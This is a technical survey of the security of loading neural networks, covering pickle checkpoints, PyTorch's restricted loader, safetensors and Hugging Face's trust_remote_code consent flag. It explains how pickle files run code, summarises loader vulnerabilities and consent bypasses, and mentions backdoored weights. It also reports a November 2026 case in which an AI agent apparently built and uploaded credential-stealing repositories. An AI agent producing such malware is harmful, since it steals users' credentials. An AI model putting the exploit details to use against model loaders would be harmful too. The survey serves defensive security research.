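# Security of declarative model formats compared with executable code for loading neural networks

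## How a neural network is stored and loaded

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that use numbers learned from data. Training a large network is expensive, so people often download networks that others have trained, usually from a model hub, a website for sharing models. Hugging Face, one of the most popular hubs, hosts over two million models. A download is a set of files, from which software on the user's machine, called the loader, rebuilds the network in memory. Serialization means writing a network to files, and deserialization means rebuilding it from them.

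The security risk in loading a model is what its files can make the machine do. Some suppliers ship executable model code, either as Python files or as saved Python objects that run on the user's machine. Others use a declarative format, a file that describes the network as data. The loader then builds the network from components it already has. Declarative formats are generally safer, but how much safer depends on what the file can express and how carefully the loader checks it.

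### What a download contains

A language model needs four things to produce output. The weights are the numbers it learned in training. The architecture is the arrangement of operations that use the weights, typically a stack of modules, which are reusable building blocks such as a linear layer. The hyper-parameters are settings the designer chose, such as the number of layers or the width of each. The tokenizer converts text into numbers and back, because the network handles only numbers.

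For example, the Hugging Face repository for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba's Qwen team, contains ten files totalling 1.52 GB, none of which is a Python file. Nearly all of that size is `model.safetensors`, which holds the weights. The hyper-parameters are in `config.json`, a 726-byte text file. Four more files, the largest of them 11.4 MB, belong to the tokenizer, and the rest are a licence, a description and some minor settings.

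The `config.json` of a larger model in the same family, with 1.7 billion weights and also on Hugging Face, is about thirty lines long. It sets the number of layers to 28, the vocabulary to 151,936 tokens (words or fragments of words) and the "hidden size" to 2,048. Hugging Face's *Qwen3*, the reference page for this architecture, defines hidden size as the dimension of the network's internal representations, which is how many numbers represent each token. These settings determine the shapes of the weights. For example, the table that converts tokens into internal representations needs 151,936 rows of 2,048 numbers, or about 311 million weights.

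Neither repository contains the code for the architecture. The configuration gives only the architecture's name, `qwen3`, and the code is in Transformers, a Python library that Hugging Face maintains and that the user has to install separately. Hugging Face added the Qwen3 code on 31 March 2025. Qwen warns on the page for the model's base version that any release of the library before 4.51.0 will stop with the error `KeyError: 'qwen3'`, because the old loader can't find the name when it looks it up. A download that contains no code therefore still needs code to run, which in this case comes from a library that the user already trusts for other reasons.

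### From download to first output

The user starts with one line of Python that gives the model's name. *Models*, a chapter of Hugging Face's online course, describes how the library then downloads the files and keeps a local copy. To find the right architecture, the library determines which of its own model classes fits the files and creates an instance of that class, according to Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*.

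Hugging Face's *Loading models* divides the rest of the loading process into three steps. The loader creates a network of the right shape with random weights, reads the trained weights from disk, and replaces the random weights with them. This basic method needs enough memory for two copies of the model. A newer method first builds an empty skeleton that records only the shapes of the weights, so memory use peaks at one copy. Very large models have their weights split across several files, with an index that maps the name of each block of weights to its file. The tokenizer loads from its own files in a similar way. Loading finishes before the network receives any input.

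To run the model, the user supplies some text. For a chat model, a template that comes with the tokenizer first arranges the user's message in the layout the model expects. The tokenizer then turns the text into numbers. In Hugging Face's course, the tokenizer of an older model, BERT, converts the sentence "Hello, I'm a single sentence!" into twelve numbers, the first and last of which are markers that the tokenizer adds. The network passes these numbers through its layers and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token based on the scores, appends it to the input and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The tokenizer turns the result back into text.

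*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) treats loading, inference (running the model on inputs) and training as separate phases, each with its own normal pattern of file and network use. The distinction between loading and running matters for security because an attack triggered by loading succeeds before the user gives the model any input, even if they only wanted to look at its structure, while a check that covers only loading misses an attack triggered at inference.

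### Code or data, complete or incomplete

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, describes how five widely used machine-learning frameworks save and load models, based on their official documentation. It draws two distinctions that are useful for what follows.

One difference between formats is how they represent the model. Code-based formats, such as the main example, pickle, which is Python's built-in way of saving objects, save program objects directly. Data-based formats describe the model's structure declaratively, for example in JSON, a plain-text notation for lists and named values.

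Formats also differ in how much of the model they store. A self-contained format stores everything needed to restore the model with a single loading call. A non-self-contained format stores only part of the model, usually the weights, and the user must supply the model's definition separately.

The two distinctions are independent. A pickled model from scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, is code-based and self-contained. PyTorch, the framework used by most models on Hugging Face, has a weights-only mode. This mode is code-based because it still uses pickle, with restrictions, but it is not self-contained because it needs a separate model definition. ONNX, an exchange format that builds models from a limited set of operators (elementary computations such as matrix multiplication), is data-based and self-contained.

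The remaining data-based formats are not self-contained, so they clearly depend on outside code. Keras, a framework closely tied to Google's TensorFlow, can save a model's weights alone. The resulting file contains no code, but the user can't use it without first building the matching architecture, with code that they import, download or paste in. If that code comes from a stranger, the user is again running a stranger's program. Digregorio and colleagues say that such formats "merely shift the trust problem". The same applies to safetensors, the format of Qwen's weights file. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) report in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* that safetensors stores numeric information and no architecture.

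A self-contained declarative file also depends on outside code, though less visibly. The main Keras format, `.keras`, is an archive that holds the weights and a JSON description of the whole architecture, and the user normally supplies nothing else. But the JSON only refers to layers by name, and the code that carries them out is in the Keras library. This is much safer than pasting in a stranger's code, since everyone uses the same library and its maintainers can fix a flaw once for all users. However, the loader must handle names carefully. If a file can refer to any Python function, and not just to layers, its author can do roughly as much as a programmer can. Digregorio and colleagues found several vulnerabilities of this kind in Keras and in skops, a format for scikit-learn models. They concluded that the file format alone does not determine security and that expressiveness matters more,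 because a format that can describe more gives an attacker more to work with.

Qwen's weights file is not self-contained, but its repository loads with one call because the Transformers library already implements the architecture. For architectures that the library lacks, a supplier can put Python code in the repository. That code runs only if the user turns on a consent flag named `trust_remote_code`.

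### What the attacker can do

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. In the 2025 paper, Digregorio and colleagues assume an attacker who can create, modify and distribute model files but has no prior access to the victim's machine and no influence over its software, its settings or the options the victim passes to the loader. The victim gets the files either from a public hub, where they are disguised as a legitimate model, or directly, for example by email. The attacker's goal is arbitrary code execution, which means running instructions of their choice with the user's permissions, when the model is loaded.

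The 2026 paper assumes the same attacker but also covers attacks during inference and training, and it counts any control over the host machine as success. It assumes that the framework is not malicious, though an attacker may misuse legitimate parts of it. It excludes attacks on the model's predictions, such as poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data.

It makes sense to bring the model's predictions back into scope when comparing formats, because a sabotaged model harms the user who downloads it even if the machine is not compromised. The attacker considered here controls only the model files, and may want to run code, steal data, crash the machine or alter the model's behaviour. The attacker cannot switch on a consent flag, but can write a description that asks the user to do so.

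Attacks of this sort occur, but at a low rate. Digregorio and colleagues loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025 and monitored how each one interacted with the operating system. The monitor flagged 23 files, about 3 in 10,000, and manual inspection confirmed that all of them were malicious. Some ran system commands, and others opened a connection that gives an outsider a command line on the victim's machine. The true rate could well be higher, because the experiment covered only loading and excluded roughly 12% of the collected files, which needed additional software to run.

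### Six security properties

People who call a model format "safe" can mean different things. Casey and colleagues list ONNX among the formats through which an attacker can inject code, while scikit-learn's documentation, which Digregorio and colleagues quote, calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for saving models. The six properties below split "safe" into claims that one can check separately, and the following sections apply them to every loading method.

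| Property | The property holds if | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No code execution on loading | During loading, the files cannot make the machine run anything except the loader's own routines for reading files and building networks. | A configuration file has the name of Python's program-launching function where a layer should be, and the loader calls it. |
| No outside effects when run | The running network only turns inputs into outputs; the files cannot make it read or change other files, open connections or start programs. | On receiving its first input, a model reads the user's private login key and sends it to a remote server. |
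| Memory safety | No file content, however malformed, can make the loader or the running network read or write memory outside the areas reserved for it. | A file understates the size of a block of weights, and the loader writes the surplus over neighbouring data. |
| Bounded cost | Loading, and each run on an input of a given size, stay within limits on memory, disk space and time that the user can know in advance. | A tiny configuration file sets a layer width so large that the machine runs out of memory and crashes. |
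| Known origin | The user can verify who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. | An attacker replaces the weights in a popular repository, and users have no means of noticing. |
| Expected behaviour | Ordinary errors aside, the network behaves as its publisher describes on every input, including inputs that an attacker chooses. | A model that reviews software approves dangerous code whenever a certain phrase appears in a comment. |

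The first property rules out more than code inside the files. Python's program-launching function is already on the user's machine, so a rule against supplied code alone would allow the example in the table, which is one of the Keras vulnerabilities that Digregorio and colleagues reported. They also demonstrated the theft of a login key, using a TensorFlow model that steals the key at inference.

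The second property concerns only what the files can cause, so the loader may still use the disk for its own purposes. For example, when a model is too big for memory, Hugging Face's loader can leave some weights on disk and read them back each time the network runs.

Memory safety overlaps with the first two properties because a skilled attacker can sometimes use a memory-safety bug to run arbitrary code. Such a bug is a programming error that lets malformed input make a program access memory it should not. Memory safety has its own row because the cause is different. A pickle file can run code because the format allows it, whereas a memory-safety bug is a mistake in one particular loader, and a patch can fix it without changing the format.

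Limits on resource use matter because adding three characters to a configuration file can make some loaders try to reserve hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Adding three zeros to the hidden size in the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen configuration, for example, increases the token table alone from 311 million weights to 311 billion. At two bytes per weight, the precision specified in the same file, the table would take up about 622 GB. A loader that creates random weights before it reads the real ones will try to reserve all of that memory.

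Establishing a model's origin means knowing who wrote its files and that the files have not changed since, and a user can know one without the other. Hugging Face advises people who load models with custom code to request a specific revision by its commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the repository. This protects against later changes but gives no evidence of who wrote the files.

Expected behaviour is the property that depends least on the file format. The violation listed in the table is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A backdoor can consist entirely of weights, so a file of plain numbers can contain one even if the loader has no flaws and the real publisher signed the file.

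## Pickle checkpoints and PyTorch's restricted loader

A pickle file contains a program that rebuilds the saved object, and loading the file runs that program. PyTorch saves models with pickle by default, so anyone who loads an ordinary PyTorch file from a stranger without further precautions runs that stranger's program. PyTorch also has a restricted loader, which runs the same kind of program but blocks most of the functions it could call. It is much safer, but it rejects some legitimate models, and researchers have twice found serious flaws in it.

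### The pickle machine

A pickle program is a sequence of opcodes, short instructions such as "push the number 1". A small interpreter inside Python, the pickle machine, executes them in order. Opcodes add and remove values at the top of a stack. The machine also has a memo, a numbered store for values that the program uses again later. When the machine reaches the opcode `STOP`, it returns the value on top of the stack as the loaded object.

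*Never a dill moment*, a 2021 article by the security company Trail of Bits, traces a 15-opcode pickle program that builds a short list. The list contains the number 1, the text "2" and a dictionary (a table of keys and values) that maps 3 to 4. The program pushes an empty list onto the stack, followed by 1, "2", an empty dictionary, 3 and 4. `SETITEM` takes the 3 and 4 off the stack and enters them in the dictionary as a key and its value. `APPENDS` moves the three finished items into the list, and `STOP` returns it.

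Up to this point the program is just a roundabout description of data. The machine can't do arithmetic, repeat steps or choose between them. The danger comes from opcodes that reach the rest of Python, which Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, sort by whether they import, invoke or alter something:

- `GLOBAL` imports. It looks up a function or class by name, anywhere in the user's Python installation, and pushes it onto the stack.
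- `REDUCE` invokes. It takes a function and a group of arguments off the stack, calls the function with them and pushes the result.
- `SETITEM` alters an existing object, as does `BUILD`, which can set an object's attributes. The object may be a part of Python that has nothing to do with the model.

Importing can be harmful even if no call follows, as Trail of Bits points out, because importing a module runs the code in it.

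Pickle has these opcodes because many objects are more complicated than lists and numbers, and Python needs a function to rebuild them. A class can define a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its arguments. When Python saves an object, it calls this method and writes the function's name and the arguments to the file. The pickle machine calls the function when it loads the file. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a class for tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up a model's weights. The class's `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from disk, along with the name of the file to read. When someone loads the model, the machine calls that function, and the tensor it returns becomes part of the model.

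However, the machine doesn't check that the function is related to the class. An attacker can define a `__reduce__` method that returns any function, or write the opcodes directly.

### A file that prints a message

The following program has five opcodes and prints a message when someone loads it.

| Opcode and its data | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL`, `builtins print` | Finds Python's `print` function and pushes it | `print` |
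| `SHORT_BINUNICODE`, `Hello World!` | Pushes the text | `print`, `'Hello World!'` |
| `TUPLE1` | Wraps the text in a one-item group, the form in which `REDUCE` expects arguments | `print`, `('Hello World!',)` |
| `REDUCE` | Takes both values off the stack, calls `print` with the text, and pushes what `print` returns | `None` |
| `STOP` | Returns the top value | empty |

The message appears at the fourth opcode, before the user has received any object. The user then gets `None`, Python's empty value, because `print` returns nothing. That would make a victim suspicious, but an attacker can avoid it by having the file discard the `None` and then build a real model. Trail of Bits showed this by using its own tool, Fickling, to insert a call that prints "Hello World!" into a pickle file of the list described above. When they loaded the file, Python printed the message and then returned the list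 intact.

The same method works with functions that run system commands. Trail of Bits also built a PyTorch model that, when loaded, lists the files in the current directory and sends them to a remote server. They pointed out that inserted code could change the model itself depending on local conditions, such as the time of day or the machine's name. Such a model could pass every test on one computer and misbehave on another.

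### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues found that, in March 2025, about 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained at least one pickle file. Applegate and Kellas (2026) report in *PickleFuzzer* that repositories with pickle files accounted for 2.1 billion downloads a month, up from 500 million two years earlier. This figure overstates how often people load pickle, since 1.7 billion of those downloads were of repositories that also offered the weights in safetensors, the main replacement for pickle. Repositories that offered only pickle still had more than 400 million downloads a month.

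More recently, Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of them. The most popular of these models came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable. Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of any age and identified pickle by file extension, which can mislead. Qin and colleagues counted only new repositories and tested the files whose format was uncertain, finding that 580 of them didn't need pickle. Still, the studies together suggest that most new models avoid pickle while many people still use older ones that rely on it. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, can also reintroduce pickle. Kellas and colleagues found versions of Qwen3 that other people had fine-tuned and published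 with an additional pickle file recording the training settings.

### How the restricted loader works

A PyTorch model file, or checkpoint, is normally an archive that stores each block of weights as a separate file. A pickle program assembles the blocks into named tensors. If the checkpoint contains only weights, this program needs only a few functions, to rebuild tensors and put them in a dictionary. It does not need `print` or anything that runs system commands.

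PyTorch 1.13 took advantage of this in 2022 with a new option for `torch.load`. Setting `weights_only=True` replaces Python's pickle machine with PyTorch's own version, which checks every imported name against an allowlist. *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the note that accompanied the original change, describes an allowlist of numbers, text, lists, dictionaries and a few other basic types, along with tensors and their storage. Given the "Hello World!" program, the restricted loader stops at the first opcode, because `print` is not on the list. Users can call `add_safe_globals` to add classes that they consider safe.

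The `weights_only` option was off by default for about two years. PyTorch began warning users of the change in version 2.4 and made `weights_only=True` the default in version 2.6. PyTorch's November 2024 announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, calls the old behaviour "inherently unsafe" because a pickle file can import and execute arbitrary functions. The new default does not apply if the calling program supplies its own pickle module.

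### Why library authors switch it off

Some checkpoints contain more than weights. A library may save a whole model object, including its own classes and records of the training run. The restricted loader rejects any class that isn't on its list.

To find out how often this happens, Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 repositories in their survey that offered only pickle. They could download and analyse the models in 1,426 of them, and compared the functions and classes each file uses with PyTorch's default allowlist. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one file used a function or class outside the list. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the last month of the survey. Many of the unlisted functions and classes came from well-known libraries, such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers.

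A library developer whose models stop loading can change how the library saves them, but that doesn't help users with existing files. It's easier to set `weights_only=False` inside the library, as flair, a library for analysing text, does. One flair model, which finds names of people and places in English text, has been downloaded over a million times. Its instructions tell users to load it with a flair function that turns the restriction off automatically. An attacker who controls only the model files therefore doesn't need to change the loader's settings.

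Extending the allowlist is better in principle, but it requires the user to judge which functions are safe. Qin and colleagues note that some models from YOLO, a family of image-recognition systems, need Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of any object. A user might miss the risk of allowing it. Many modules contain references to other modules, so an attacker who can call `getattr` may be able to reach a forbidden function from a permitted object.

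### Flaws in the restricted loader

Ji'an Zhou and Lishuo Song, security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, report in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025) that `weights_only=True` did not cover TorchScript files, which `torch.load` also accepted. TorchScript stores a model as a program for a separate engine inside PyTorch. Zhou and Song studied that engine and achieved arbitrary code execution with the restriction switched on. *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), Conference Intel's unofficial summary of a related talk, attributes the attack to two of the engine's more than 2,000 built-in operators, one that writes files and one that reads them.

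OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the problem 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. In those versions, people who followed PyTorch's advice to turn on `weights_only` were still vulnerable. The fix, in version 2.6, stops `torch.load` from passing a file to the TorchScript loader when `weights_only` is on. Upgrading is not always easy, and one user of version 2.1.2 asked on PyTorch's developer forum whether copying that one change into the old version would be enough.

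In this case, PyTorch had added a restriction to a function that already accepted several kinds of file, and one kind bypassed the restriction without any failure in the allowlist itself. The designer of a new format can avoid this problem by giving it a loader that reads only that format.

The more recent flaw, CVE-2026-24747, was in PyTorch's version of the pickle machine. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) also credits Zhou with finding this one and describes two errors. The loader ran `SETITEM` on objects that were not dictionaries, and it did not check that the declared size of a block of weights matched the data in the archive. These errors could let a malicious checkpoint corrupt memory and potentially run arbitrary code. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists all PyTorch versions before 2.10.0 as affected.

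The two errors may well work together. Python uses the same operation to set a dictionary entry and to write a number at a chosen position in a tensor. If a file declares a tensor to be larger than the data behind it, a write near the tensor's supposed end would land in memory that belongs to something else. This requires no forbidden name, because an allowlist controls only which functions and classes a file can obtain. The loader also has to check each action that the opcodes perform on permitted objects.

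Pickle loaders are difficult to check because the format has no official specification. Python contains three programs that read pickle, two for loading and one for analysis, and anyone who builds another must work out the rules from their code. Applegate and Kellas generated random pickle programs, ran them through all three and found 14 differences in behaviour. They also cite an earlier study in which 25% of the projects examined had written their own restricted loaders insecurely.

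PyTorch has fixed both flaws, making the restricted loader a large improvement on plain pickle, which no patch could stop from running code in files without also breaking legitimate files. Still, in October 2025 PyTorch added a description of the limitations of `weights_only` to its security policy and documentation.

### PickleBall: an allowlist for each library

PyTorch's default allowlist is the same for every model, so it rejects files from libraries that define their own classes. Kellas and colleagues built a tool, PickleBall, that creates a separate allowlist for each type of model using the library's source code, which shows most of what a benign file needs. The file has to be able to rebuild the parts of the model defined in that code, and it shouldn't contain functions that play no role in rebuilding them.

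PickleBall analyses the library before anyone loads a model. It starts with the class that defines the model and keeps a queue of classes to examine:

1. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall finds the function that the method returns and allows files to import and call it. It then adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue.
2. If a class has no such method, PickleBall allows files to import the class and create instances of it. It then adds the subclasses and the types of the class's attributes to the queue.

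No class enters the queue twice, so the analysis terminates. It produces a list of names a file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds for the libraries tested.

When the user loads a model, PickleBall's modified pickle machine enforces both lists. It also prevents a file from changing a function's internal name, because an attacker could otherwise relabel a function that files may only import as one that they may call. If a file imports something outside the import list, the machine substitutes a stub that raises an error when anything uses it. The forbidden function can't run, but the model can still load if nothing uses the stub. For example, 12 flair models contained classes for training records that the analysis had missed, and they still loaded because nothing used those records.

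Python code is hard to analyse automatically, since a variable can hold different types at different times and programs can add attributes to an object after creating it. The program that saved the model is also usually unavailable. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis worked properly. They added the restricted loader's existing allowlist to cover PyTorch's own building blocks, much of whose code is in C.

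The PickleBall evaluation used 252 benign models made with the 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Of the malicious models, 82 came from Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners, which are tools that inspect pickle files before loading. A benign model passed if it loaded with PickleBall and gave the same output on a test input as when loaded with ordinary pickle.

PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), while PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 157 (62.3%). Both blocked all 84 malicious models. The 95 benign models that PyTorch's loader rejected all came from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote (for audio) and two versions of YOLO. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models but only 19 of the 63 YOLO models. Most of the YOLO failures occurred because the files refer to the same class by different names, for example with and without the library's name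 in front.

PickleBall blocked every malicious file in the test. The files relied on functions such as `eval` and `system`, which run whatever text an attacker supplies and which are not on any of PickleBall's allowlists. None of the files was designed to defeat PickleBall, so the result shows that it stops the attacks people were using, but gives little evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows its rules.

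Such an attacker would have to combine permitted functions in unintended ways. Kellas and colleagues compare this to a known technique for attacking ordinary programs, in which the attacker calls existing functions in a harmful order rather than supplying new code. They knew of no such attack on PickleBall but did not rule one out. PickleBall's lists can permit more than the models use, which leaves some room for such an attack. Models from huggingsound, a speech-recognition library, import three names and call two functions, but PickleBall's policy for them permits 767 imports and 61 calls.

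### Which properties pickle provides

The table compares plain pickle with PyTorch's restricted loader on the six properties. It assumes the loader uses its default allowlist and a PyTorch version that includes both fixes.

| Property | Plain pickle | PyTorch's restricted loader |
|---|---|---|
| No code execution on loading | No. Calling functions named in the file is how the format works. | Yes by design, but both known flaws broke it in earlier versions. |
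| No outside effects when run | No. Loading can replace part of the model with a function that acts later. | Yes, as far as the checkpoint is concerned. The code that runs the network comes from elsewhere. |
| Memory safety | No. Code from the file can corrupt memory. | Intended, but dependent on correct checks in the loader. CVE-2026-24747 was a failure of those checks. |
| Bounded cost | No. Code from the file can use any amount of time or memory. | No. The allowlist restricts which functions a file can call, without setting a budget for time or memory. |
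| Known origin | No. A pickle file does not identify its publisher. | No, for the same reason. |
| Expected behaviour | No. Code from the file can alter the weights during loading. | No. The weights can contain a backdoor. |

The restricted loader's protection against outside effects covers only the tensors and simple containers that a default checkpoint can hold. It does not cover an architecture that the supplier provides as a Python file.

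## Python code shipped with a model and the setting meant to block it

Some suppliers publish the Python code for a model's architecture along with its weights. Loading the model then runs that code with all the user's permissions, no matter how safe the weight format is. Hugging Face's libraries block this code unless the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. Leaving the flag off is good protection, but in 2026 researchers disclosed five flaws that allowed a repository to run code anyway. In most of them, the code ran through a path that the consent check did not cover.

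### Why authors ship code

Transformers already has the code that Qwen3's configuration file relies on, but it won't have the code for a newly invented architecture, such as one that represents word order differently. Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* explains how to publish that code with the weights so that anyone can use the model. Otherwise, as Siddiq, Romel and colleagues point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), every user has to write the architecture again by hand.

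Supplied code is often needed only temporarily. The repository of DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, includes a Python file that defines the configuration class `DeepseekV3Config`. Hugging Face's current list of built-in architectures includes a class with the same name, so the library now has its own code for this type of network.

Siddiq and colleagues searched five model hubs for repositories with code that a loader might run, identifying them by a tag or by file names. They found 36,697 such repositories among the 2.1 million on Hugging Face (1.74%), and nearly two thirds of the 36,697 were for generating text. The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. Every repository on two small hubs, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, relied on its own code.

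These percentages are small, but the number of new repositories with code grew quickly on Hugging Face, from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues link the peak to the release that month of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Qwen3 can't explain much of it, since it came out on 29 April and Transformers already included its architecture.

### When the code runs and what it can reach

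Supplied Python code has up to four opportunities to run:

- **Installation.** Some models come as a Python package that the user installs first. If the installer has to build the package from source, it runs the package's own build script.
- **Import.** Python executes a file from top to bottom when a program first imports it. Most of the lines only define functions and classes, but any other instruction in the file runs immediately.
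- **Construction.** To create the network, the loader calls the setup method of the supplier's model class.
- **Use.** The class also has a method that carries out the network's calculations, which runs every time the network processes an input. In a language model, this happens at least once for each token of the reply.

Importing comes before the loader reads any weights. Code that acts during use can instead wait for a particular input or date.

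Siddiq and colleagues traced which Python files the loader could reach from its usual starting points, and found that 67,009 of the 128,487 files in their collection could run during loading. The true number may be slightly higher, because Python programs can choose what to import while running, which is hard to trace in advance.

Once the code runs, the operating system treats it like any other program the user has started. The code can read the user's login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them over the network. It can also add itself to a file that runs whenever the user opens a command line, so that it still runs after the user deletes the model. None of this requires administrator rights. In a company, the machine that loads the model may be an automated test system with access to the company's other software.

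Most of the shipped code appears not to be malicious. Siddiq and colleagues scanned it for known malware patterns and found matches in 7% of the Hugging Face repositories that contain code, but more than four fifths of the matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics format. Semgrep, one of the tools used to check for careless programming, flagged 4.6% of the repositories, and about 65% of the weaknesses it classified were unsafe deserialization, mainly the use of pickle. Code written without malicious intent can therefore still put the user at risk by opening a pickle file without restrictions.

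### How the consent settings work

In Transformers, a repository's `config.json` can include an `auto_map` field, which maps the library's general-purpose loading classes to classes in the repository's own Python files. When the loader needs one of these files, it checks the `trust_remote_code` flag. It downloads and imports the file if the flag is on, and otherwise stops or asks the user for permission.

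The flag is off by default. Hugging Face advises users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. A user can't allow the code to define a network while denying it access to files or the internet. Siddiq and colleagues found that none of the five hubs had a comprehensive sandbox for supplied code, which is an environment that limits what a program can use.

PyTorch has a separate system, `torch.hub`, that loads models from GitHub repositories. Each repository contains a Python file, `hubconf.py`, with one function for each model. According to PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025), the system imports the repository's code as if the user had installed it as a package, then calls the chosen function. Loading a model this way always runs the repository's code, whereas most models in Transformers can be loaded without running code from their repositories.

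For years `torch.hub` also had no consent check. Version 1.12 added a `trust_repo` setting, and an older version of the documentation gives its default as `None`. The default is now `"check"`, which asks the user for permission unless the repository is on a trusted list. PyTorch's source code lists four owners as trusted from the start, including `pytorch` and `facebookresearch`. The check also covers the functions that list a repository's models or show their help text, because these import the repository's code too.

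Answering yes adds the repository to the list, so later versions of its code can run without another prompt. The system's helper for downloading weights is also a weakness because, unlike `torch.load`, it still defaults to `weights_only=False`.

### Malicious repositories in November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the software security company JFrog described a group of Hugging Face repositories that used `auto_map` to steal passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. The first repository supposedly contained a version of Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta. Its `config.json` pointed to the attacker's Python files, which ran as soon as someone loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` on.

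The code collected settings and access tokens from the machine, including any token for Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that allows its servers to contact Hugging Face might not notice this traffic, because model downloads use the same site.

The attacker had also put the same code in two pickle files and added commands to the template that arranges chat messages. ThreatRoundup notes that PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the pickle files and that Transformers renders templates in a sandbox, which stops the commands from running.

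JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the repository, but could not identify the person directing it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran the code on its own machine and published its own API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which drew no warning from Hugging Face. This model had no weights, so a scanner that looks for dangerous pickle files would have had nothing to examine.

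Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The flag worked in this case, since the Python files could not run unless the user turned it on.

### CVE-2026-4372: a setting that loaded a kernel

Language models spend much of their computing time on attention, the step in which the network relates each token to the others. Transformers can use several implementations of this step. Since March 2025 it can also download one from Hugging Face as a kernel, a small program optimised for particular hardware. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains how a value in `config.json` came to control the download, even with `trust_remote_code` off. Pluto, which discovered the flaw, attributes it to three design decisions:

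1. The loader copied every field it didn't otherwise handle from `config.json` onto an object in the program, without comparing the names with a list of permitted fields. An attacker could therefore set `_attn_implementation_internal`, which the library's developers had meant for internal use.
2. The developers had protected the neighbouring cases. When the library read a file, it overrode the public version of this setting, and when it wrote a file, it removed the internal version. But it did not remove the internal version when reading.
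3. The kernel loader interpreted any value of the form `owner/repository` as the address of a kernel on Hugging Face. It downloaded the Python package at that address and imported it without asking for consent.

The attacker needed two repositories, one with the code and the other with an ordinary-looking model whose configuration had one extra field. The code ran before the loading function returned. The model could then work normally, so the user would have no reason to suspect anything.

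The attack worked only on machines that also had the optional `kernels` package installed. Pluto lists Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x as affected, because earlier versions lacked the code path from the setting to the kernel loader. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0, which seems too broad given Pluto's account of the code.

Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of affected versions in the roughly six months before the fix, but only about 1.7 million of `kernels`. Downloads are a poor measure of users because automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly, but the gap suggests that the attack would have failed on most installations. Pluto argues that the vulnerable machines were often the most valuable targets, because servers with graphics processors are more likely to have `kernels` installed.

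Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, nine days after Pluto's report. The loader now ignores the internal attention setting and a similar one. The kernel loader also requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection.

### CVE-2026-5241: a file that supplied its own consent

LightGlue, a model for matching points between images, contains another model with its own configuration. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), version 5.2.0 of Transformers read a value for `trust_remote_code` from LightGlue's `config.json` and used it when loading the inner configuration. An attacker could set that value to true, and the loader would then run the attacker's Python code even if the user had explicitly set `trust_remote_code` to false.

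This mistake is simpler than the kernel flaw and didn't require an optional package. The flag is supposed to record the user's decision, so the supplier should never set it. OSV lists only that one version as affected.

### Diffusers: a check and a load in separate steps

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Such a model typically consists of several networks, and code called a pipeline runs them in order. If a model needs a pipeline that the library lacks, its repository can supply one as a Python file. The `trust_remote_code` setting should block that file by default.

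In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) traced three catalogued flaws to the way the library split checking for consent and running custom code between two functions. The first function downloaded the configuration and looked for custom code. If it found any and the user had not consented, it stopped. Otherwise it downloaded the remaining files. The second function read the files from disk, determined which code they required and ran it without checking for consent again. Custom code that the first function missed but the second found could therefore run without the user's consent.

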